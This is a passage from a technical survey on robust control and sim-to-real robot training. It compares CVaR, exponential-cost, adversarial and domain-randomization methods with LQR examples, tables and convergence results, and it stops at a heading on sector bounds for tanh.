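CVaR and the exponential cost both lie between the average and the worst case. CVaR equals the average at ε = 1 and, in this example, reaches the worst case at ε = 0.1. Policy B has the lower CVaR for any ε below 0.63. For small θ, the exponential cost is roughly the average plus θ/2 times the variance. Policy A has a variance of 32.5, so its exponential cost is about 3.06 at θ = 0.01. As θ grows, the tenth simulator dominates and A's exponential cost approaches 20. B has the lower exponential cost once θ exceeds 0.052.

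The worst case does not depend on probabilities. If the bad simulator came up once in a million draws instead of once in ten, B would still be better by the worst case, but A would be better by every other row of the table. The designer also has to choose a value for ε or θ, and ε is easier to interpret because a sensible θ depends on the unit of cost. If the cost is measured in cents instead of dollars, θ has to be divided by 100.

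### Risk-sensitive control and its link to H-infinity

Control theorists studied the exponential cost long before it was used to train robots. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved the problem of minimizing the expected exponential of a quadratic cost for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The best controller is still linear, but its gains depend on the strength of the noise. He also showed that the same controllers solve a game in which a second player chooses the disturbance.

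The balancing robot's LQR gain doesn't depend on noise strength. Under the exponential cost, the best gain changes with noise strength because stronger noise makes very high-cost runs more likely. Doubling the noise variance has the same effect on the gain as doubling θ. The table uses a = 1.5, a noise variance of 1, and the exponential cost per time step over a long run.

| θ | Best gain k | Average cost | H-infinity norm | Norm must stay below | Stable for a up to |
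|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LQR) | −1.087 | 2.63 | 2.52 | no limit | 2.09 |
| 0.05 | −1.192 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 3.16 | 2.19 |
| 0.10 | −1.321 | 2.84 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.32 |
| 0.15 | −1.485 | 3.21 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 2.49 |

The H-infinity norm here measures how strongly the noise affects the state and the input together. If the loop amplifies a disturbance of size w by a factor g, the disturbance adds g²w² to the cost. The noise is normally distributed, so the probability density of w falls like exp(−w²/2), and the average of exp(θg²w²) is infinite once g reaches 1/√(2θ). A controller therefore has a finite exponential cost only if it is stable and its H-infinity norm is below 1/√(2θ). Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, credit this result to Keith Glover and John Doyle.

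For the balancing robot, no gain brings the norm below 1.80, so above θ = 0.154 every controller of this form has infinite cost. Just below that value, the best gain is close to −1.5, which is also the safest gain against errors in a. Penalizing rare, high-cost runs led to a controller that tolerates model errors, even though the designer never specified a set of plants.

Many controllers usually satisfy a given H-infinity bound, and *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988) describes all of them. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, prove that the controller among these that maximizes a certain entropy integral is the optimal risk-sensitive controller, which connects a method for random noise with one for worst-case disturbances. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic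 Control* (2022) combines the two differently, by adding a worst-case disturbance of limited average power to the random noise. The problem reduces to LQR without the worst-case disturbance and to H-infinity control without the noise.

The exponential cost is awkward for learning algorithms because, as Zhang and colleagues show, it can stay finite right up to the edge of its allowed region. The LQR cost rises without limit as a gain approaches the edge of stability, which keeps an algorithm that takes small downhill steps away from that edge. For the balancing robot with θ = 0.1, the edge of the exponential cost's allowed region is at k = −1.198. The cost is about 6.0 just inside the edge, compared with 4.5 at the best gain, and infinite outside it. The LQR gain of −1.087 is outside. A program that estimates the cost from simulated runs would still get a finite number there, so it might not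 detect that the gain is outside the region. Zhang and colleagues prove that two refined versions of gradient descent never leave the allowed region if they start inside it and take small enough steps, and that both find the best gain.

### Robust Markov decision processes and rectangularity

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a plant as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state the policy picks an action, which incurs a cost and leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A robust MDP replaces these probabilities with a set of possible ones, and the policy minimizes the worst expected cost over the set. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits the idea to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and to later work by Wiesemann and colleagues.

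The standard solution assumes that the set is rectangular, meaning that an opponent, usually called nature, may pick the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. The lowest guaranteed cost V(s) from state s then satisfies

V(s) = min over a of max over p in P(s, a) of [c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

where c is the immediate cost, p(s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A computer can solve this by updating one state at a time, as it would for an ordinary MDP. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), some optimal policy then always takes the same action in the same state. If nature has to choose once per state for all actions together, a weaker form of the assumption, the policy may need to choose its actions at random (*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision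 Processes* (2023)).

Simulators with physical parameters rarely fit the rectangularity assumption, because one friction coefficient affects every state at once. For example, a robot crossing a hall might have to brake and then slide a crate. On a slippery floor, braking costs 10 and sliding costs nothing. On a rough floor, the costs are reversed. The crossing costs 10 on either floor, but a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery during braking and rough during sliding, which raises the worst-case cost to 20. If a detour always costs 15, the robust policy takes it, even though that combination cannot occur and crossing would cost only 10.

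Without the rectangularity assumption, even finding the worst-case cost of one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a convex polyhedron, according to a proof cited in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023). Control engineers face a similar trade-off when choosing between a single uncertainty block and μ.

Researchers have looked for sets between these extremes. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors that vary independently, and gives an algorithm for evaluating a policy. However, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this evaluation is NP-hard in general, even with a single factor. Additional assumptions make it tractable, but they also make the sets equivalent to rectangular ones. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov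 Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with a single overall limit on the errors, because the known hardness proof uses many constraints.

### EPOpt and the worst sampled simulators

A robot's states are continuous and too numerous for such tables. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) instead applied CVaR to a neural network policy. At each iteration, it draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the runs with the lowest returns, such as the worst 10%.

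They found that using a small fraction ε from the start made learning unstable, because a policy that learns only from failures explores too little to find good behavior. When comparing values of ε, they therefore trained on all 240 runs for the first 100 iterations and on the worst fraction ε for another 100.

The main test used a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. Its torso mass varied from 3 to 9 around a mean of 6, and ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied. The table shows returns (higher is better) on a grid of simulators.

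| Training | Mean | Median | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 3,362 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Most of the improvement in the mean came from ordinary domain randomization (the row for ε = 1). Compared with that, training on the worst 10% lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Rajeswaran and colleagues say that a return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper stays up for the whole episode. By that measure, the hopper fell in more than a quarter of the tests after ordinary domain randomization and in 5 to 10% after training on the worst 10%.

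The 5th percentile improved much less, and even the policy trained on the worst 5% still fell in some simulators. The results don't change smoothly with ε. The 10th percentile was lower for ε = 0.4 and 0.5 than for ε = 1, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each simulator contributes only one run per iteration, so the worst runs may include some from easy simulators that had an unlucky start.

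In another test, the torso mass was fixed at 6 during training while the other parameters varied. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass varied too. A policy can thus gain some tolerance to errors in a parameter that was not varied in training, but the method doesn't predict how much. All of these tests were in simulation.

### Training against an adversary

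In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) modeled their method on the game behind H-infinity control. They argue that nobody can list every way a simulator differs from reality, but that many differences act like extra forces. High friction, for instance, resembles a force that opposes motion. They therefore train a second neural network, the adversary, to push the simulated robot at chosen points, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between the two networks, starting with the policy, and keeps one fixed while the other learns.

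An adversary that sees the state is more dangerous than random noise because it can time its pushes. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the adversary learned to push the pole further over once it tilted, much as the worst disturbance does in the H-infinity game. A limit on the adversary's force takes the place of ε. The limit must be low enough that some policy can still do the task, and a limit of zero gives ordinary training.

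Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, with and without an adversary, on five simulated tasks. On four of them, adversarial training gave a higher average return even when nothing disturbed the robot during testing. The fifth task, balancing a pole on a cart, was too easy to show a difference. The best single policies differed less. With adversarial training, the best return rose from 5,418 to 5,854 for a two-legged walker and from 5,093 to 5,444 for a running robot, but fell slightly for a hopper and a swimmer.

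When the tests changed the robot's mass or the friction, policies trained against an adversary lost less of their return than policies trained in one fixed simulator. The experiment didn't compare adversarial training with randomizing mass and friction directly, which takes much less effort, so it doesn't show which works better.

*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the equivalence between adversarial and risk-sensitive training to train a policy for the exponential cost by solving a game against a hypothetical adversary.

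### When adversarial training destabilizes a linear system

In 2020 Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined the alternating procedure on linear systems, where the solution of the game is known. One of their examples has a single state variable:

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t)

The policy is u = −Kx and the adversary is w = −Lx. The cost at each step is x² + u² − 2.07w², so the adversary pays a fee for every push. Each player changes only its own gain, and the loop multiplies the state at every step by

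2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

The solution of the game is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88. The program uses the exact gradient of the cost, so any failure comes from the procedure, not from a lack of data.

The policy starts with K = −4.6. Without an adversary, the state is multiplied by a factor of 0.63 at each step, so the system is stable. The adversary then raises L. At L = 2.47 the factor reaches 1, and the state no longer shrinks. The policy's part of the cost is 22.2x² at each step, while the adversary's penalty is only 12.6x², so the total cost grows without limit and the adversary gains by making the system unstable.

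The second failure starts from a better policy, K = −6.6. The best adversary against it is L = −2.56, and the system remains stable. The program then fixes this adversary and improves the policy. Because the adversary is fixed, the objective subtracts its penalty of 13.6x² at every step, whatever the policy does. Moving K toward −2.92 reduces the policy's own part of the cost to 9.5x² and lets the state persist, so the net cost stays negative indefinitely. Training therefore moves the policy toward instability.

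These two starting points differ in whether they meet an H-infinity condition, which requires the gain from the weighted disturbance to the cost to be below 1. Under this condition, the adversary's penalty for destabilizing the system exceeds its reward. In this example, K meets the condition only between about −6.66 and −4.95, although any K from −8.22 to −3.78 stabilizes the system without an adversary.

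Zhang and colleagues prove that K converges to the solution of the game if it starts inside this narrower range and the program recomputes the best adversary after every small change to K. Every policy along the way then satisfies the condition. If the first policy doesn't satisfy it, the program can reduce that policy's H-infinity norm until it does. When K started at −4.6, this reduction was enough to make even simple alternating steps succeed. Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which a good starting point didn't help because the adversary took several steps per round without reaching its best response.

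The 2017 robot experiments limited the adversary's force and did not penalize it, so the second failure can't happen there in the same way, but the more general problem remains. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that on systems that are hard to stabilize, an adversary learns to cause failures more easily than a policy learns to prevent them. Too strong an adversary can make the final policy less robust. They propose a constraint based on dissipation, a concept from control theory that limits how much a disturbance can increase a system's stored energy.

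### When the worst sample is the worst case

The highest cost (equivalently, the lowest return) over a set of sampled simulators is the true worst case if the sample includes every simulator. Testing policy A in all ten simulators reveals its cost of 20. But ten random draws with replacement miss the bad simulator 35% of the time. A designer who then minimizes the worst sampled cost will choose A, because its cost appears to be 1.

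The samples can also include the points where the cost must be highest. The balancing robot's cost increases with |a + k|, so for a between 1.2 and 1.8 the worst value is always at one of the two ends. Simulating both ends is enough to find it, while a thousand random draws would almost surely miss both ends by a little.

A third possibility is to prove a limit on how fast the cost can change as a parameter varies. If the cost changes by at most L per unit of the parameter, and the tested values are a distance h apart, the true worst cost exceeds the worst tested cost by at most Lh/2. However, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and such a limit is hard to prove for a robot whose feet hit the ground.

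In all other cases, the worst sample only shows that the worst case is at least that bad, even if a scenario bound limits how often a new plant does worse. Similarly, a learned adversary can show that a policy is vulnerable by finding a push that topples the robot, but its failure to find one doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the adversary may be poorly trained. The Riccati equation gives the exact worst case in the linear game, but no comparable formula exists for the simulated hopper.

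### Robot training in 2025 and 2026

Recent robot training still draws parameters at random from ranges that engineers set by hand. *SimVLA* (2026) trains a robot to move around a kitchen and handle objects without practice on the real machine. For every simulated robot, it draws the static friction uniformly between 0.7 and 1.0 and multiplies the joint controllers' gains by random factors with a standard deviation of 10%. It also varies the cameras, lighting and objects.

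Training on the average remains common partly because it has practical advantages. Nguyen-Le and Matni consider the ability to run many randomized simulators in parallel a key reason for domain randomization's success. Training on the average uses all of those runs, whereas EPOpt with ε = 0.1 discards nine tenths of them. It also tolerates randomization ranges that are too wide. If no policy can succeed in one of the simulators, the worst case is equally bad for every policy, and the algorithm has nothing to improve. An engineer may therefore do better to train on the average and then use CVaR or an adversary to look for failures.

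None of these objectives helps if the real robot lies outside the family of simulators. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example with a safety budget, which limits the expected cost of unsafe events. The more rewarding of two actions stays within the budget in every simulator but exceeds it in the real environment, where an unsafe outcome is slightly more likely. This can happen however close the simulators are to reality. Neither changing the distribution over simulators nor training for the worst case among them would help, because the action is within budget in all of them. The engineer could rule the action out by training with a stricter budget, but would need to estimate how far the simulators may be from reality to decide how strict to make it.

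## Domain randomization and robust control compared on linear systems, 2020 to 2026

Nobody knows the best policy for a walking or grasping robot, so experiments can only show that one training method beat another on a few tasks. LQR problems allow a more exact comparison. If an engineer knows the matrices A and B, the Riccati equation gives the best controller and its cost. If the engineer has to estimate A and B from N experiments, the resulting controller has a higher cost on the real plant. Researchers call the difference the excess cost, and they compare design methods by how quickly it falls as N grows.

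The excess cost falls faster than the estimation error because the cost is nearly flat around its minimum. For the balancing robot with a = 1.5, a certainty-equivalent design that assumes a = 1.6 has a cost 0.043 above that of the best design, and one that assumes a = 1.55 has a cost only 0.011 above it. Halving the error divides the excess by about four. Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√N, so the excess cost can shrink as 1/N.

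Horia Mania, Stephen Tu and Ben Recht proved this 1/N rate for certainty equivalence in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). Sarah Dean, Mania and colleagues proved only a 1/√N rate for a robust design in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020). With a hundred times more data, the certainty equivalence bound falls a hundredfold, while the robust bound falls only tenfold. Fujinami and colleagues improved the robust bound to 1/N in their 2025 paper on sample efficiency and added domain randomization to the comparison.

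### Three designs from one data set

Every entry of A and B is unknown. In each of the N experiments, the engineer feeds random inputs into the plant for T steps and records the states. Least squares then gives an estimate θ̂ of all d unknown parameters. The engineer also computes the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how precisely one experiment determines each parameter. Together they define a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ with

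(θ − θ̂)ᵀ (N F) (θ − θ̂) ≤ 16 (d + ln(2/δ))

If N is large enough, this set contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ. Its width shrinks as 1/√N. The set is very conservative. With one unknown parameter and δ = 0.05, it extends 8.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 for an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

Certainty equivalence uses only θ̂. Robust control minimizes the largest excess cost in the ellipsoid, and domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a uniform distribution on the same ellipsoid.

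Fujinami and colleagues' bound for domain randomization contains a term proportional to the variance of the randomization distribution. For the uniform distribution on the ellipsoid, this variance shrinks as 1/N, so the term does not worsen the bound's rate. If an engineer sets a range by hand and never narrows it, the term stays the same however many data are collected. The theorem therefore does not cover the usual practice in robotics. The bound would be lowest with zero variance, which is certainty equivalence, so it proves that randomizing does little harm when data are plentiful, but does not prove that it helps.

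### Leading terms and burn-in

Each bound has a leading term, which dominates when N is large, and a burn-in time, the number of experiments after which the bound holds. The table omits constant factors and the parts of the burn-in time that all three designs share. The last column gives the burn-in factor for an example with a = 1.05, described below.

| Design | Leading term | Factor in the burn-in time | Its value in the example |
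|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ times the larger of 1 and ‖B‖¹⁶ | 4 × 10²² |

The matrix F⁻¹/N describes the remaining error in the estimate, and H describes how much excess cost an error in each direction causes. The trace of their product adds up the contributions from all d directions, while the robust term multiplies the largest contribution by d. For example, if three directions contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the trace is 1.2 and the robust term is 3. With a single unknown parameter, the two are equal. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson proved in 2021 that, as the amount of data grows, no method of turning such data into a controller can improve on the trace term by more than a constant factor.

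P solves the Riccati equation for the true plant and is large when the plant is hard to control. The distance r measures how easily one controller can handle many plants at once. Any set of plants within distance r of the true one must contain a plant whose LQR gain stabilizes the whole set and keeps the state's variance below a fixed limit. If r is large, a robust design can work with a rough estimate.

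Fujinami and colleagues prove all their upper bounds for domain randomization and robust control. They only conjecture that robust control is slower in the long run, because nobody has proved a matching lower bound. They also conjecture that domain randomization needs less data than certainty equivalence before it works, but more than robust control. Their bounds give a different order, with the longest burn-in time for domain randomization. However, these burn-in times are sufficient but not necessary, and a requirement of 10²² experiments is clearly far more than the methods need in practice.

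The conjecture about burn-in is hard to prove because a controller could have a very high cost on plants close to the real one and still have a good average cost by doing well on others. The existing proof rules this out only when the ellipsoid is tiny. A worst-case design limits the excess cost on every plant in the set, including the real one, so a proof is possible with less data.

### An estimate of 1.01 for a plant with a = 1.05

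The example in the sample-efficiency paper has the same equation as the balancing robot, with random noise added at each step. The true a is 1.05, and the cost at each step is x² + 1000u². Because this cost penalizes control effort so heavily, the best controller for any given a does little more than keep the plant stable. If the estimate of a is 1.01, certainty equivalence gives k = −0.0424. With this k, a + k is 0.968 on the estimated plant, so the state decays slowly, but 1.0076 on the real plant, so the state grows by about 0.8% a step and doubles roughly every 90 steps.

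A 4% error in a is therefore enough to make the design useless. Robust control avoids this over a wide range. For any set of plants with a between 0.3 and 1.8, the LQR gain for the largest a in the set stabilizes every plant in the set. A worst-case design over a set that includes the real plant must also choose a gain that stabilizes it, since any other gain would have infinite worst-case cost.

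Suppose the confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 1.06 and the noise has variance 1. The table compares the long-run cost per step of the three designs when the estimate is correct and when a is actually 1.05.

| Design | Gain k | Cost if a = 1.01 | Cost if a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | 44 | infinite |
| Domain randomization | −0.082 | 56 | 123 |
| Robust control | −0.088 | 58 | 117 |

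Both cautious designs come close to the lowest possible cost for a = 1.05, which is 112. But if the estimate is right, their costs are about 27% and 33% above the minimum. With more data, the interval narrows and all three gains approach the best gain for the real plant.

### The three-state experiment

Fujinami and colleagues tested their predictions on a plant with three state variables and one input per variable. Each variable grows by 1% a step and is weakly coupled to its neighbours. The cost function again weights effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviation, and the engineer has to estimate 18 parameters. For each amount of data, the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds and compared the median excess cost.

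Domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As the amount of data increased, the excess cost of domain randomization fell faster than that of robust control, eventually matching the rate of certainty equivalence. Robust control's advantage with little data agrees with the theorem, while domain randomization's was found experimentally and has no proof.

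The robust design in this test was only approximate, because minimizing the worst excess cost over the whole ellipsoid is hard to compute. The program instead used the scenario approach with 30 random points from the ellipsoid. Thirty points cover very little of an 18-dimensional set, so a design for the whole set would probably have been more cautious. It might have stabilized the plant with even less data and then converged more slowly, but the experiment did not measure this.

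They also compared certainty equivalence and domain randomization on a simulated pendulum whose mass, length and gravity were unknown. The controller repeatedly planned a short sequence of torques, using either the estimated pendulum or 15 random pendulums with parameters near the estimate. Over 100 seeds, randomization again did better with little data, and both methods improved at a similar rate with more data. The randomization range shrank as 1/N, faster than typical estimation errors do, so the test did not use the distribution from the theorem. It also did not include a robust controller.

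### Averages over unlimited time and over short episodes

Domain randomization is much closer to robust control on LQR problems than it usually is in robotics, because the average LQR cost is infinite if a gain fails to stabilize any set of plants with positive probability. In the example, any gain weaker than −0.06 leaves plants near a = 1.06 unstable, so its average cost is infinite.

This protection is weaker when a program estimates the average from a sample of plants. A gain of −0.058 fails only for a above 1.058, the top 2% of the interval. A random sample of thirty plants includes none from this range 55% of the time, and the estimated average is then finite. The true average is also a poor indicator that a gain is close to the limit where the average becomes infinite. At a gain of −0.0601, almost at the limit, it is 160, compared with 68 at the best gain.

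In short episodes, an unstable gain can even have a lower cost than the best long-run gain. One example is the plant with a = 1.05, started at rest, where the certainty-equivalent gain of −0.0424 is unstable and the best long-run gain is −0.106.

| Episode length | Average cost per step, k = −0.0424 | Average cost per step, k = −0.106 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 71 | 90 |
| 100 steps | 249 | 103 |
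| Unlimited | infinite | 112 |

A learning algorithm that trains on 40-step episodes would select the unstable gain, which is better over 40 steps because the state has no time to grow and the gentler controller uses less control effort. Bounded rewards have a similar effect, because they limit how much a rare fall can lower the average. The results for LQR therefore don't show that a robot policy with a good average return is stable across its simulators.

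### Does training find the lowest average?

Minimizing the average cost is difficult because the gains that stabilize a plant generally do not form a convex set. Maryam Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent still finds the best gain for a single LQR problem if it starts from a stabilizing one. Their proof relies on gradient dominance, which means that the slope of the cost can be small only where the cost is close to its minimum. The average cost over several plants may lack this property, because the slopes for the individual plants can cancel at a gain that is not the best.

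*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the first convergence proof for gradient descent on the average cost. The method samples M plants once and minimizes their average cost. If the plants are similar enough, their gradients nearly agree and the average cost has gradient dominance, so gradient descent gets as close as desired to the lowest average cost over the sampled plants. The gap to the best result on the whole distribution shrinks as 1/√M.

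"Similar enough" is a very strict condition. For the balancing robot around a = 1.5, the formula allows a to vary by only about one part in a hundred million, whereas averaging worked in earlier examples with a range of 0.6. Fujinami and colleagues expect the condition can be relaxed. In their numerical tests, differences between the plants made gradient descent fail only when no single gain could stabilize them all.

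Gradient descent also needs a first gain that stabilizes every sampled plant. To find one, the program multiplies A and B by √γ, with γ below 1, which makes every plant easier to stabilize. For the balancing robot with a up to 1.8, a gain of zero stabilizes the scaled plants if γ is below 0.31. The program improves the gain on these easier plants and then raises γ a little. With a gain of −0.5, γ can rise to 0.59. When γ reaches 1, the gain stabilizes the original plants. Fujinami and colleagues prove that this procedure succeeds under the same condition on similarity. They also tried it on a real rotary pendulum with only coarse parameter estimates. The randomized controller kept the pendulum upright more often than an LQR controller designed as if those estimates were correct.

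In March 2026, Nguyen-Le and Matni proved that training also converges if the program draws new plants throughout, as is usual for robots. Each step uses the average slope over a fresh batch of plants. If the batch is large enough, the slope is accurate enough that, with high probability, the gain remains stabilizing and its cost comes within a chosen distance of the minimum. Further steps are not guaranteed to reduce the cost. The proof again assumes a stabilizing start and a very narrow distribution, which they call very restrictive.

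Both versions were tested over 1,000 trials on a linear model of a cart balancing a pole between 0.2 and 0.8 metres long. One version used fresh plants at every step, and the other used the same eight plants throughout. Each had memory for eight plants at a time and took 10,000 steps. Using fresh plants took 40.5 seconds per run on average, compared with 33.1 seconds for fixed plants, but the resulting controllers had a lower average cost over the full range of lengths and differed much less from run to run. With fixed plants, the result depends on which eight the program draws, and avoiding this is worth the extra 22% of computing time.

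In September 2026, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie replaced gradient descent with policy iteration. Their method computes the cost of the current gain on every sampled plant, then holds these results fixed and solves linear equations for a new gain. It moves only part of the way toward the new gain, since a full step might destabilize one of the plants. They prove that a small enough step keeps all the sampled plants stable and that, if the average cost is smooth, each such step lowers it.

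This part of the result requires an initial gain that stabilizes all the plants, but the plants don't need to be nearly identical. It ensures only that the gradient of the average cost tends to zero. Convergence to the best gain again requires gradient dominance, which they assume. In one pendulum example, with mass and length varying by 25%, policy iteration moved almost straight to the best gain from one starting point. From another, it first had to move away from the edge of the stable region.

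### One controller for a = 1.1 and a = −1.1

Sometimes no fixed gain can work, however good the optimizer is. In their September 2026 paper on policies with memory, Fujinami and colleagues give a small example in which a is either 1.1 or −1.1:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t)

With the controller u(t) = k x(t), the plant with a = 1.1 is stable only if k is between −2.1 and −0.1, and the plant with a = −1.1 is stable only if k is between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single k stabilizes both. Control engineers call the task of finding one controller that stabilizes several plants simultaneous stabilization.

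One step of memory is enough to solve this example. Let the controller respond to the previous state instead of the current one:

u(t) = −0.21 x(t−1)

Without control, both plants multiply the state by 1.21 over two steps, because 1.1 and −1.1 have the same square. A push based on the previous state therefore acts in the right direction on either plant. The closed loop is

x(t+1) = a x(t) − 0.21 x(t−1)

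Its eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.25 for a = 1.1, and −0.85 and −0.25 for a = −1.1. After a disturbance sets x to 1, the states are as follows.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| a = −1.1 | 1 | −1.10 | 1.00 | −0.87 | 0.75 | −0.64 |

The controller never has to find out which plant it is acting on, since the same formula works for both.

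Longer memory can help with more complicated sets of plants. Fujinami and colleagues' training program starts with a memoryless controller and raises γ as before. If γ stops rising, the program gives the controller one more past state and starts again. They ran it on ten pendulums with masses and lengths drawn between 0.5 and 5. The average cost fell substantially only when the controller used the current state and four earlier ones.

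Nobody can calculate in advance, for every case, how much memory the controller needs. Vincent Blondel and Michel Gevers proved in 1993 that, for three or more plants, no test using a finite number of arithmetic operations and comparisons can always decide whether one linear controller stabilizes them all. A program that keeps adding memory to the controller may therefore run forever.

Fujinami and colleagues also extend the convergence proof to controllers with a fixed length of memory. This proof also requires the plants to be very similar, and the condition becomes stricter as the memory grows. Because the plants with a = 1.1 and a = −1.1 are far apart, the proof does not explain why memory helps with that pair, a limitation they acknowledge.

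Some pairs of plants defeat every linear controller, even with unlimited memory. In another of their examples, the input b is uncertain:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t), with b = 1.1 or b = −1.1

The sign of b, which determines which way the control input moves the plant, is unknown, and no single linear controller can stabilize the plant for both signs. Let D(z) and N(z) be the polynomials that describe a linear controller with memory. The closed loop then has the characteristic polynomial (z − 1)D(z) − bN(z), with leading coefficient 1. A stable polynomial with leading coefficient 1 must be positive at z = 1, but this one equals −bN(1) there, which cannot be positive for both signs of b. A nonlinear policy can handle both plants by applying a small input, observing the result, and then choosing the direction. A neural network with memory could learn to do this, though no LQR convergence proof covers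 such a policy.

### Discrete problems and the assumption about the true plant

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2022), Xiaoyu Chen, Jiachen Hu and colleagues instead modeled the simulator as a family of Markov decision processes with adjustable parameters. They bounded how much worse a policy trained with domain randomization does in the real environment than the best policy for that environment. Under certain conditions, this gap is small even without training on real data. The results also depend on the policy having memory, because it has to learn from its observations which environment it is in.

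All these guarantees assume that the true plant belongs to the modelled family. The sample-efficiency theorem requires that some choice of A and B describes the real plant exactly. The convergence theorems cover only plants in the chosen distribution, and Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that the real environment is one the simulator can produce. Fujinami and colleagues note that the success of domain randomization in robotics is often attributed to its tolerance of models with the wrong form, which their theory does not address.

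More data can make a wrong model more dangerous. Suppose half of each push takes effect immediately and half one step later:

x(t+1) = 1.8 x(t) + 0.5 u(t) + 0.5 u(t−1)

The engineer knows the coefficient 1.8 but not about the delay, and estimates b in the model x(t+1) = 1.8x(t) + bu(t) from experiments with independent random inputs. The estimate converges to 0.5 because only half of each input appears in the next state, and the confidence interval shrinks around that value. All three designs then approach the LQR gain for b = 0.5, which is −2.60 if the cost is x² + u².

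This gain almost halves the state at every step on the model, but on the real plant the state oscillates and grows by 14% a step. Any gain between −2 and −0.8 would have stabilized the real plant.

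## Stability proofs for neural network controllers, 1997 to 2026

The convergence proofs for LQR cover linear gains, but most robot policies are neural networks. After training, a network is a fixed formula with known weights, so an engineer can try to prove that the loop containing it is stable. The proof usually puts the network where robust control puts the unknown block Δ, in a feedback loop with the plant. The network is known but too complicated to analyze exactly, so the proof replaces it with an inequality that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. A loose inequality makes the calculation easy but also covers other networks, some of which may destabilize the plant.

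### Lipschitz bounds and small gain

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes each result through an activation function. Two common choices are tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. A single activation function with its weights and bias is called a neuron.

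The crudest inequality describes the whole network with one number, its Lipschitz constant. This constant is at most L if the network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If zero input gives zero output, L also bounds the network's gain. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability when L times the plant's gain is below 1.

Neither tanh nor ReLU has a slope above 1, so the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices is a valid Lipschitz bound L. This bound can be much too high. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its two weight matrices each have a largest singular value of √2, which gives a bound of 2. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews a tighter method called LipSDP, which solves an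 LMI for the whole network, and several faster approximations for deep networks.

A better estimate of L doesn't help if the plant is unstable. Take the loop

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − tanh(0.8 x(t))

in which the controller is a network with one neuron. Without it, x grows by 20% a step. The controller's Lipschitz constant is 0.8, and from this number alone one can conclude only that

|x(t+1)| ≤ 1.2|x(t)| + 0.8|x(t)| = 2|x(t)|

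so x might double at every step. In fact, tanh(0.8x) is close to 0.8x when x is small, and each step removes about 60% of the deviation. The bound misses this because it also covers a controller that pushes equally hard in the wrong direction.

The small-gain condition fails for every unstable plant, because a network whose output is always zero satisfies any Lipschitz bound but leaves the plant unstable. In Wang and colleagues' LMI version, the plant's part of the condition is AᵀPA − P + I < 0, which has a positive definite solution P only if A is already stable.

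### Sector bounds on tanh

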